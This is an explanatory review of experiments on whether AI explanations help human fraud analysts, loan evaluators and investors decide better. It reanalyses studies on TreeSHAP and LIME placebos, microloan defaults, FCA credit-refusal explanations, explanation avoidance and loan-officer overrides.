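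The analysts were less confident with the placebo explanations than with the real ones. They also rated the available information as worse with the placebos than when they had seen only the transaction data, although the data were still on the screen. Evidently, analysts can tell real explanations from placebos but do not make better decisions with the real ones.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time the placebos appeared, near the end of the experiment. Decisions with random inputs were 11 seconds faster in total than those with TreeSHAP, which seems to support this. But the difference disappears when escalation time is excluded (49.1 seconds against 48.1), so the analysts may have spent as long on the random lists as on the real ones and escalated less often.

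### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two studies therefore disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues imply, and more about the effect of showing analysts the score.

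The fraud rate accounts for part of the difference, because analysts who approve most payments are much more accurate when most payments are honest. The middle column below applies the first experiment's shares of frauds caught and honest payments blocked to a set of payments of which 15% are fraudulent.

| Shown to the analyst | First experiment, as published | First experiment, adjusted to 15% fraud | Second experiment |
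|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After the adjustment, the results of the two experiments are within about three points of each other in every condition except the one where analysts saw the score without an explanation, where they differ by ten points. The adjustment also changes the ranking in the first experiment, putting explanations ahead of data only. Explanations looked helpful in that experiment largely because analysts who saw the score without one did so badly.

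The reason is unclear. The condition included only 200 payments, and analysts agreed on the shared ones no more often than expected by chance, so an unlucky sample may have contributed. The option to escalate also helped analysts in the second experiment, because every escalation counted as a correct decision. But they escalated only 2.2% of payments when they saw the score, too few to close a ten-point gap.

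Measuring regret instead of accuracy doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two experiments either. With 15% fraud and purchases of equal value, the rates in the first experiment imply a regret of 13.8% for the score alone and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations, so explanations would still have looked useful. The second experiment deserves more weight because it used more payments and was closer to the analysts' real work, but each experiment is a single result, and both used the same three analysts.

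### How much three analysts can show

The experiment included all three analysts the merchant had available for this work, so it covered the system's real users. These analysts may differ from fraud analysts elsewhere, and three people are too few to show whether explanations help beginners more than experts. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recall that the analysts had to take time from their normal jobs to participate, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

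Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't show that there is none. Martin and colleagues' 90% intervals for regret run from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and from 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. By a rough calculation from these intervals, TreeSHAP could lower regret by as much as 2.4 percentage points or raise it by as much as 3.4, and either change would matter to the merchant.

Analysts stopped 49% of frauds with the score alone but only 38% to 41% with explanations, which is a reason for concern. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so this difference could easily be chance. It could also come from the order of the stages, which was the same for all three analysts. They approved 72% of payments with data only, 81% with the score and 86% with irrelevant inputs, so they may have become more lenient over time.

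Because the order was fixed and practice normally makes people faster, practice may account for some of the time that the score seemed to save. It can't explain why analysts became slower once they had explanations, so that result is more convincing. With longer use, though, they might have learned to read the explanations quickly. In interviews, the analysts said they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which they didn't get during the experiment.

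The payments date from late 2019, and the model and explainers are from about the same time. A newer model might be more accurate inside the review band, which would change how often an analyst should override it. The same decisions could also produce a different ranking for a bank that loses less than the merchant from a missed fraud or more from an angry customer.

Neither experiment counted how often analysts corrected wrong scores and overturned right ones. A score in the review band doesn't clearly classify a transaction as fraudulent or legitimate, so analysts had no obvious prediction to override. The merchant could provide one by applying the 21% cutoff to calibrated scores and showing analysts the resulting recommendation.

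### What the analysts asked for

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for more context around the attributions, such as how the highlighted inputs had corresponded to past decisions. This would let them check an explanation against evidence outside it. An analyst who is told only that a distant device raised the score will find that hard to judge. It would be more useful to know that analysts had seen the same pattern in 40 earlier payments, 30 of them fraudulent (invented figures).

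They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant data would be easier to find. In the experiment, the explanation gave analysts more to read on top of 112 data fields. Moving the important fields to the top could save time without analysts having to interpret contributions.

Martin and colleagues asked the analysts to rate how important each field was for different reasons to approve or reject a payment, from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important). For fraud-related reasons, the fields listed by the three explainers averaged between 2.05 and 2.21. The explainers thus listed moderately relevant fields, and often not the ones the analysts would have checked first. The ratings alone can't show whether the lists were poor or the model had found patterns the analysts didn't know about.

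The experiments tested only feature attributions, not similar past cases or source passages, although the analysts' first request was close to asking for similar cases. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the second experiment, conclude that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making", but that conclusion is too broad for these results to support.

Their own article includes a more encouraging example from outside finance. In a simplified experiment on matching academic papers to reviewers, participants did better when the software highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile than when they saw only the model's score. These highlights showed relevant data without explaining the model. Standard explanations of the model made participants more confident but less accurate.

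*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to predict when an explanation will help by calculating how much it could add to what people already know or can work out. In a reanalysis of an experiment on detecting deception, examples of similar cases and LIME highlights both had substantial value by this measure, and participants made better decisions with them. Participants also did better with random highlights, which is another reason to include a placebo. In a task on judging the sentiment of texts, the explanations contained little that participants lacked, and participants improved little. Explanations may similarly add little for fraud analysts who already have the full transaction and the score.

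### Written explanations in newer systems

More recent systems often turn attributions into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A classifier scores each customer, TreeSHAP selects the ten inputs that contributed most to the score, and a language model writes a short account of the warning signs for the analyst.

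An early version showed analysts the TreeSHAP charts directly. They found the charts slow to interpret and had to know how the model defined its inputs, which fits the delays in the fraud experiment. They preferred the written accounts and said these "draw attention to specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". If that is right, the accounts added to the analysts' usual checks, which is better evidence of their usefulness than preference alone.

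During a month of live use, three analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as money mules, compared with 61% for the bank's older rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed cases more than doubled, from about 129 to 269. But the bank replaced the rules with a better classifier at the same time as it added the written explanations, and no analysts worked with the new scores alone, so the improvement may come entirely from the classifier.

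An alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, so a persuasive written account could also raise the 89% figure by leading analysts to accept wrong alerts. Checking some confirmed cases against later police findings, or having a second analyst review them without the written account, would show whether this happens.

Before choosing a language model, Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate the explanations that three models wrote for 20 alerts. The chosen model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and the others scored 3.65 and 2.55. Common errors included overstating a contribution, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test didn't cover alerts about innocent customers. The required format includes red flags, and a fluent list of them could make a wrong alert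 harder to reject.

Other new work also does not measure analysts' decisions. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) describes a study in which 24 professionals compared a list of transaction features with a written rationale for two suspicious cryptocurrency cases, rating qualities such as trust, clarity and usefulness. The merchant's analysts reported more confidence without deciding better, so such ratings are weak evidence that either format would help. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) argues that evaluations of investigation tools should also cover whether the evidence is faithful and useful to analysts, and whether it makes them defer too readily to the machine.

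Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, shows why persuasive writing needs this kind of test. He gave uncertain cases from a simulated payment dataset to a language model, which investigated each one and wrote a rationale for its decision. The language model was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% for applying a threshold to the classifier's score. In most cases where the two disagreed, the language model had replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and each time it gave a coherent reason. An analyst who read only the rationale would have had little indication that the original score was right.

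## Experiments on explanations with people judging loans and forecasts

The merchant's fraud analysts made no better decisions with explanations than with the score alone. Loan evaluators at a large Asian microloan company seem to have benefited more from explanations. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a two-stage field experiment there by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and Yingjie Zhang of Peking University. They varied how much the evaluators knew about each applicant, whether they worked with an AI system, and whether they saw the reasons for its recommendation.

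### Rich data and reasons at a microloan company

W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's university, describes what the evaluators saw. With limited information, they saw 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and repayments to other microlenders. With rich information, they saw 60 more, many of which loan officers rarely see, including alcohol and tobacco purchases, spending on online games, phone use and visits to shopping centres or hospitals. The explanation showed why the AI had made its recommendation, so it was closest to a feature attribution. The outcome was the share of loans that defaulted.

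| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company used AI | Not specified | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | Rich | 10.6% |
| Evaluators with the AI's explanation | Limited | about 10.3% |
| AI alone | Rich | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI's explanation | Rich | 3.1% |

The 10.3% is an estimate based on the article's reported fall of 2.5 percentage points from the rate for evaluators with limited information. That rate is assumed to be 12.8% in the table.

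Most of the improvement came from the AI. With rich information, the default rate was 5.4 percentage points lower for the AI alone than for evaluators alone. Evaluators who saw the AI's explanations lowered it by another 2.1 points, which Lu and Zhang report was statistically significant. By a rough calculation, a difference of that size needs about 700 approved loans in each group to be significant at the 5% level.

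Measuring the effect of the explanation requires a comparison with evaluators who had rich information and the AI's recommendation but no reasons. Lu and Zhang report that these evaluators did no better than the AI alone. Neither did evaluators who saw explanations but had limited information. If the default rate without reasons was close to the AI's 5.2%, the explanation lowered it by about two percentage points. The true effect could be smaller, because a significant gain in one group and an insignificant gain in another do not prove that the groups differ.

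A lender can also lose good business while its default rate falls. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 applicants, of whom 52 would default, and evaluators then refuse 100 of them, including 24 of the future defaulters. The default rate falls from 5.2% to 3.1% (28 of 900), but 76 people who would have repaid get no loan. The AI could also lower its own default rate by approving fewer people, so a fair comparison would hold the number of approvals constant.

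### Whether explanations made the evaluators think again

Lu and Zhang explain the result using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In their account, a large amount of information makes the task hard enough to require slow thinking, and the AI's reasons give evaluators an example to reason from. Evaluators then connect the inputs the AI highlighted with others they had overlooked. In an invented case, the AI treats heavy phone use at night as a risk. The evaluator notices that the applicant also spends most nights at a hospital and concludes that she probably works there.

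The results across the conditions fit this account, since an explanation can't prompt much rethinking when the evaluator has only 12 familiar items to consider. Lu and Zhang also found that evaluators reduced a gender bias in the AI's decisions. The AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and evaluators who saw its reasons tended to correct for this.

But simpler processes could produce the same results. An evaluator who sees online gaming at the top of the list may just discount it, without thinking harder about anything else. The explanation may also show evaluators which few of the 72 items are worth reading. That would help when information is rich and make little difference when it is limited, as Lu and Zhang found.

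A placebo like the one in the fraud experiment could help separate these possibilities. If evaluators did as well with randomly chosen reasons as with the real ones, the benefit would come from being prompted to think again. If they did as well when the screen only highlighted the AI's most important inputs, without showing how they affected the score, the benefit would come from finding the right data.

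### Overrides aimed at wrong scores

*The Power of Disagreement* (2025) describes a related field experiment in which Lu and others varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons, testing all four combinations. Evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, and the size of the gain varied across the four conditions.

In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that showing evaluators the reasons made their overrides more selective without making them disagree much more often. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. This is close to the test that matters here, since a similar number of overrides corrected more wrong scores. This test requires knowing, or estimating, how refused applicants would have repaid.

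Evaluators were most likely to disagree usefully when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, an applicant's regular repayments to another lender might count in her favour while the same loan counted against her. Such a contradiction was a useful warning in this experiment, though it doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Other differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to disagreement without improving the evaluators' decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse.

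The result is encouraging, but it isn't fully independent support for Lu and Zhang's other experiment, because the two studies have researchers in common and similar settings.

### Four explanations and three kinds of mistake

An explanation may reveal some mistakes and hide others. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online, as consumers rather than analysts, and asked them to imagine that they had applied for credit. Each participant accepted or challenged five decisions by a simple algorithm and earned money for right answers.

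The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations, all in the form of tables:

- All data: every input available to the algorithm, including those it ignored, with its source and the average for past applicants.
- Factors used: only the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt the application.
- Combined: the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance, direction, source and average.
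- Combined plus rule: the same, with the exact rule behind the decision.

Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three wrongly refused credit. In one, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, did not exist. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low credit use. In the last, it did not consider important information, including an income of £280,000. The table shows how many participants judged each decision correctly.

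| Decision | All data | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant data | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Average | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

With about 2,200 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at most about three percentage points, so the large falls in the fourth and fifth rows are not due to chance. Explanations of the algorithm's logic made people slightly better at spotting a false entry but much worse at spotting bad logic. Adding the rule alone cut the share who noticed the overreliance on one factor by 12 points.

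Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. A false entry may be easier to find when there are fewer data to check. People who see the algorithm's logic may also check whether it followed that logic instead of asking whether the logic makes sense. The experiment was not designed to test either idea, but the effect of adding the rule fits the second one well. Participants challenged false entries about as often as before, so they had not simply become more willing to accept refusals.

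The design suggests a third reason, which is that only the all-data explanation compared the inputs the algorithm ignored with the average for past applicants. An income of £280,000 would stand out in that comparison. The other explanations left those inputs out, so participants could still find the income in the applicant's profile, but nothing drew their attention to it. If the comparison is what helped, a screen that shows only the inputs that affected the score could hide the best evidence that the score is wrong.

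Participants who saw the algorithm's logic understood some of it better. In these groups, 83% to 85% could identify the most important factor, compared with 67% in the group that saw all the data. More of them also felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72%), but they challenged wrong decisions less often.

The experiment's design limits what a lender can conclude from it. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a far higher share than an analyst would normally see. Someone who challenged every refusal would have been right 80% of the time, almost as often as the best group. Each type of mistake appeared in only one case, and only the false entry could be checked objectively. For the others, the researchers judged correctness by their own predictions of missed payments, but a cautious loan evaluator might reasonably refuse someone with a recent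 debt collection account. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment shows which explanation worked best but not whether any was better than none.

### Missing evidence in forecasts of share prices

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, made an early case for including missing evidence in an explanation. Their classifier used 23 inputs, such as recent returns and the price-to-earnings ratio, to predict whether a share's price would be higher or lower after 10 business days. It was right 58.5% of the time in their test.

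Their method compares what an input contributed to this prediction with what it usually contributes to predictions of the same class:

effect = θᵢxᵢ and importance = θᵢx̄ᵢ

where θᵢ is the classifier's weight for input i, xᵢ is the input's value for this share, and x̄ᵢ is its average value in training cases of the predicted class. If recent momentum usually adds 0.80 to the total for a rising share but adds only 0.05 for this one, momentum is missing evidence. The software turns such comparisons into short sentences, which it can combine with definitions from Wikipedia.

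Missing evidence can mean that a prediction is doubtful or, as Biran and McKeown point out, that the remaining evidence is unusually strong. Pointing out missing evidence could be useful beyond share prices. For example, a screen could display a high clean-energy score with a note that the company's reports omit the share of revenue from clean energy, which most high-scoring companies disclose.

Biran and McKeown tested the explanations by asking 33 online workers with no special investing experience to decide whether to buy anonymised S&P 500 shares. The workers saw the prediction alone, or with a chart of the main inputs, a written explanation, or both. The predictions covered 487 shares over two weeks in July 2016. The two workers who made the most virtual money received large bonuses.

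| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Purchased shares that rose | 56.6% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Workers who found the information helpful | 45.8% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 84.4% |

Biran and McKeown report that every kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. The chart and text together improved it by 8.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14 points if we treat all answers as independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each worker answered about 59 questions.

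All four groups were right far less often than someone tossing a coin would be. The published figures imply that about 79% of the shares rose, but the workers bought only 22% of all the shares with the prediction alone and 31% with the chart and text. In a rising market, buying more shares improves accuracy. Even if chosen at random, the nine extra purchases per 100 shares would add about 9.2 × (0.79 − 0.21) = 5.3 percentage points to accuracy, well over half the gain. The workers also chose somewhat better with explanations, but the shares they bought still rose less often than the shares overall.

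The workers reportedly agreed with 85% of the predictions when they saw no explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Biran and McKeown write that the classifier predicted about as many rises as falls. If so, people who bought only 22% of the shares could have agreed with at most about 72% of the predictions.

The experiment is weak evidence that explanations help people judge predictions. It also can't show that mentioning missing evidence helps, because no group saw the same text without it. People did about equally well with the chart and the text.

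### Choosing not to see the reasons

In these experiments, the researchers decided who saw an explanation, but in much of the software analysts use at work, they have to open it themselves. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) used real $10,000 loans from a private US lender to study who chooses to see an explanation.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers. Participants considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. The AI gave one borrower less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. They could follow the AI and fund only the first borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid.

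Chan's trial registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes three versions of the explanation. All three included a vague description of how the AI worked. The second added SHAP values for the borrower's finances, and the third added them for finances, race and gender. In a comparison condition, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

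About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanation. They avoided the explanation 8.8 percentage points more often, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. If three quarters of the participants could choose whether to see the explanation, as Chan planned, the margin of error would be at least 4.5 points in either direction.

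The effect faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender. This suggests that some participants preferred not to learn that the profitable choice relied on race or gender, rather than just wanting to save time. When other participants could reduce people's bonuses, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had followed a biased recommendation after choosing not to find out about the bias.

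When the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to favour treating the two borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most participants still followed the AI. If the AI's 90% risk estimate was right, most borrowers who received a loan through an override would default. Participants objected to how the AI had reached its score, and their estimates of its accuracy did not explain their choices.

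### Undervalued explanations and evidence on request

Chan's second experiment tested whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate.

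This fact should make the explanation more valuable. Suppose, hypothetically, that the gap is the reason for half of all such labels. Before participants know why the borrower was out of work, they put the risk of default at 60% whatever the reason for the label. They would predict default either way, so the explanation doesn't improve their predictions. Once they know about the certificate, the risk is 10% if the gap caused the label but still 60% if something else did. Without the explanation, the average risk is 35%, so they should predict repayment and will be right 65% of the time. With it, they can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and will be right ½ × 90% + ½ × 60% = 75% of the time.

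Participants' willingness to pay instead fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. Loan evaluators often have this kind of private information, for example from a phone call with an applicant. They might also fail to see that it makes the AI's reasons more useful.

Analysts who would benefit from evidence may not read it if they have to request it. If 45% of analysts read an explanation and it raised their accuracy by four percentage points, the average gain across all analysts would be only 1.8 points. A firm couldn't measure the benefit by comparing cases where analysts opened the evidence with cases where they didn't, because analysts may open it mainly for cases they already doubt.

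Showing all the evidence every time also has drawbacks, as the fraud analysts' slower decisions suggest. A reasonable compromise is to display one or two relevant items by default and make the rest available with a click. A firm that pays evaluators based on loan repayment should be especially careful about making all of the evidence optional.

Chan's participants were online workers who earned small bonuses, and professionals who must answer for their decisions may look at explanations more often. The avoidance that depended on pay also involved race and gender. A sustainability analyst has less reason to avoid a passage about wind turbines. An analyst whose fund wants to keep a profitable company might prefer not to open a passage about its coal mines, but that would need testing.

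### Why the results differ

The experiments set explanations against different alternatives and measured success in different ways, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

| Experiment | Participants | Main comparison | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microloans | Working loan evaluators | AI deciding alone | Fewer defaults |
| Credit refusals | UK consumers | A table of all the data | Right judgements about the algorithm's decisions |
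| Share prices | Online workers | Prediction alone | Right choices to buy or avoid |
| Loan pairs | Online participants acting as loan officers | Different pay and explanations | None; choices to look and to override |
| Fraud | Three working fraud analysts | Score alone | Less revenue lost |

The type of mistake also affected whether people caught it. Consumers noticed a false entry whichever explanation they saw, but often missed faulty reasoning when an explanation set it out. Lu's loan evaluators could catch faulty reasoning, perhaps because their lending experience had taught them enough about borrowers to recognise a contradiction. However, no experiment here compared professionals and novices on the same cases.

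The microloan and fraud results are the hardest to reconcile. Both groups were professionals with rich information and reasons, so under Lu and Zhang's account, the fraud analysts should have improved too. The results may differ because the fraud analysts already worked with such data every day, whereas the 60 items given to the loan evaluators were mostly new to them. The fraud experiment was also small enough to miss a moderate benefit.

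The choice of cases may matter even more, since the merchant's analysts worked mainly inside the review band. In a plain-language summary of *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang suggest that machines should handle borderline cases and that people help most where an applicant's features show no consistent pattern. If so, analysts working in such a band see many cases where they can add little and miss some confident scores that they could correct. A lender could test this by giving evaluators a random sample of applications from outside the band, with explanations for half of them.

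## What reviewers add when they can depart from a lending score

Evidence shown beside a score can improve decisions only if reviewers can improve on the score. The microloan evaluators did so when they had rich data and the AI's reasons. Other lending studies measure the same ability by examining what happens when people depart from a machine's recommendation, mostly without varying the reasons they see. How much reviewers add in these studies gives a rough idea of what better evidence could build on.

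### A slider for credit limits

Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which makes the suppliers lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that bought credit scores from a company called Credit2B. Credit2B used a neural network to predict whether a customer would pay on time, then turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. Many suppliers found it hard to lend a different amount because their rules required staff to attach the Credit2B report to each approval.

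In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended limit. Staff could drag it up or down to reflect what they knew about a customer, and the figure in the report changed with it. Neither group knew about the experiment. Credit2B didn't record how people moved the slider, so the researchers compared the amount each supplier actually lent with the recommended limit. The gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. Their total lending did not change detectably. They made small cuts to many limits and large increases to a smaller number, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

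These choices led to better results over the next two months. Costello and colleagues report a 13% larger fall in late payments for suppliers with the slider. They counted a payment as late from the first day it was overdue, which is much milder than what banks usually call a default, but these suppliers also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. Their customers' scores at Experian, a separate credit agency, improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

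The improvement came mainly from private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies and private firms with an account, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. This is probably because a model can gather data on a firm that publishes financial statements or posts about its products, while a firm that does neither is known mostly to the people who trade with it. In line with this, suppliers had more often written comments about the customers whose limits they moved furthest from the recommendation.

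Suppliers with the slider did worse on customers who bought from many competing suppliers. These customers paid late more often, and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points more. The suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business, since their total orders rose by 68% more than the other group's. If so, late payments alone are an unfair measure of their judgement. But the order figures come partly from customers' own projections and don't show which customers placed the orders.

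The researchers did not register these customer groups in advance, so some of the differences could be due to chance. An automated search identified similar groups as the most important, but it measured importance by how much suppliers departed from the model, not by whether the departures improved outcomes. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Loan officers with the last word

At a small-business lender in China, loan officers decided on loans until 2020, an AI system decided from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have decided with the AI's recommendation in front of them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by a different team from the one behind the readable credit model, examines 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024 (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

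The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and writes down the reasons. On average, the officers approved larger limits than the AI recommended (161,846 yuan against 126,947), at lower rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer terms (25 months against 17).

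To isolate what the officer added, Chen and colleagues compare the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms:

contribution = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount borrowed

In the worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that the borrower would have borrowed half as much with half the limit, so on the AI's terms the company would have lent 50,000 yuan and made 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is therefore (5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

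That result depends entirely on the assumption about borrowing. The AI's limit would also have let this borrower draw 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had done so at the AI's higher rate, the company would have made about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would be −1.05%. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with larger limits draw more. But officers may give larger limits to people who plan to borrow more, which would produce the same pattern.

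Across all loans, the estimated profit averages 13,153 yuan for the officers and 12,109 for the AI. The officers' average contribution is 0.21% of the amount borrowed, and for about 43% of loans it is negative. The company almost always recovers the money it lends, so a larger loan nearly always earns more. The average therefore reflects the officers' willingness to lend more than their ability to spot bad borrowers.

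### When the officers helped and when they did harm

Differences between loans are more informative than the average because an error that affects all loans equally cancels out when loans are compared. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons to identify soft information. They also looked for signs of conflicting interests, tiredness and reluctance to rely on the AI. The table converts their separate estimates for each feature into yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed, relative to loans without that feature.

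| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Officer writes a long comment | 25.3% | +370 |
| Officer notes the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
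| Decision at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |
| Decision close to a public holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Staff handling the application work in a remote area | 12.6% | −600 |
| Officer is behind colleagues' usual pace | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1,470 |

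The officers added most when they learned something in conversation that no database held, such as a daughter's willingness to help with repayments, but these gains were smaller than the losses from their other changes. They did relatively badly when they adjusted the AI's terms for borrowers with several loans, whose cases involve a complicated calculation that suits the AI. Sharing a borrower's origins also made officers' adjustments worse on balance, perhaps because leniency toward people from home outweighed any useful local knowledge.

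These are correlations, and the labels are open to dispute. Chen and colleagues treat a request for documents that the AI has already processed as a sign of distrust in the AI, but an officer might ask for them because the case looks doubtful. This correlation also stopped being significant when the researchers analysed all the features together. If borrowers draw the same amount whenever the AI's limit allows it, all three signs of conflicting interests (shared origins, remote staff and a slow pace) still matter, but only two of the five signs of soft information do.

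From July 2024, the company gave the default rate of an officer's loans as much weight in evaluations as the number approved. Information about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and shared origins did less harm. But losses on borrowers with several loans grew, and tiredness began to matter. Officers who cared more about quality seem to have relied more on their own judgement, even where it was poor. The company also reorganised its loan department around the same time, so the new policy may not be the only cause.

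### A few well-aimed overrides

Lu told ASU News that the algorithm in *The Power of Disagreement* was already highly accurate, and that the evaluators added value by correcting a small number of its mistakes, with no general shift towards approving more or fewer loans.

An invented example shows why evaluators made worse decisions when they disagreed with the algorithm too often. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants, and its reasons look contradictory for 4 of those 10 and for 2 of the 90 it gets right. An evaluator who overrides all six contradictory cases corrects 4 decisions and makes 2 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of two. If she also overrides ten cases that only look unusual, of which 2 are wrong and 8 are right, she ends up with four fewer correct decisions than if she had accepted every score. When the algorithm is usually right, a warning sign has to be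 much more common among wrong scores than among right ones before it justifies an override.

Lu concludes that lenders should set rules for when evaluators may override a recommendation and then review how the overrides turn out. The Chinese lender's records suggest that such a review could cover how each override was made, since one based on a stated new fact deserves more confidence than one made in a hurry for a borrower from the officer's home province.

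### Why a yes or no can beat a full score

Reviewers can also make decisions worse than the score alone would. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, and paid them a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, and others saw the exact score. The rest learned only whether the score was above a cutoff, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group.

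The specialists who saw a yes or no with the cutoff at 50% made the most accurate decisions. They were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and they decided about 7% faster. They were right 6 points more often than those who saw no score. Cutoffs of 30% and 70% did not work as well.

People can do better with less information because they often draw the line between approval and refusal in the wrong place. For example, suppose an accurate score gives 20 of 100 applicants a 20% chance of repaying, 20 a 40% chance, 20 a 60% chance and 40 an 80% chance. If correct approvals and correct refusals count equally, the specialist should approve everyone above 50%, but she is too cautious and approves only people whose chance seems to be at least 70%.

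With the exact score, she refuses the 20 applicants at 60% and is right about only 8 of them, whereas approving them all would have been right for 12. If she learns only that an applicant is above 50%, she can't separate the applicants at 60% from those at 80%. Their average chance of repaying is 73%, which is high enough for her to approve them all.

| What the specialist sees | Whom she approves | Right decisions (of 100, on average) |
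|---|---|---|
| Exact score | The 80% group | 68 |
| Above 30%, yes or no | Nobody | 44 |
| Above 50%, yes or no | The 60% and 80% groups | 72 |
| Above 70%, yes or no | The 80% group | 68 |

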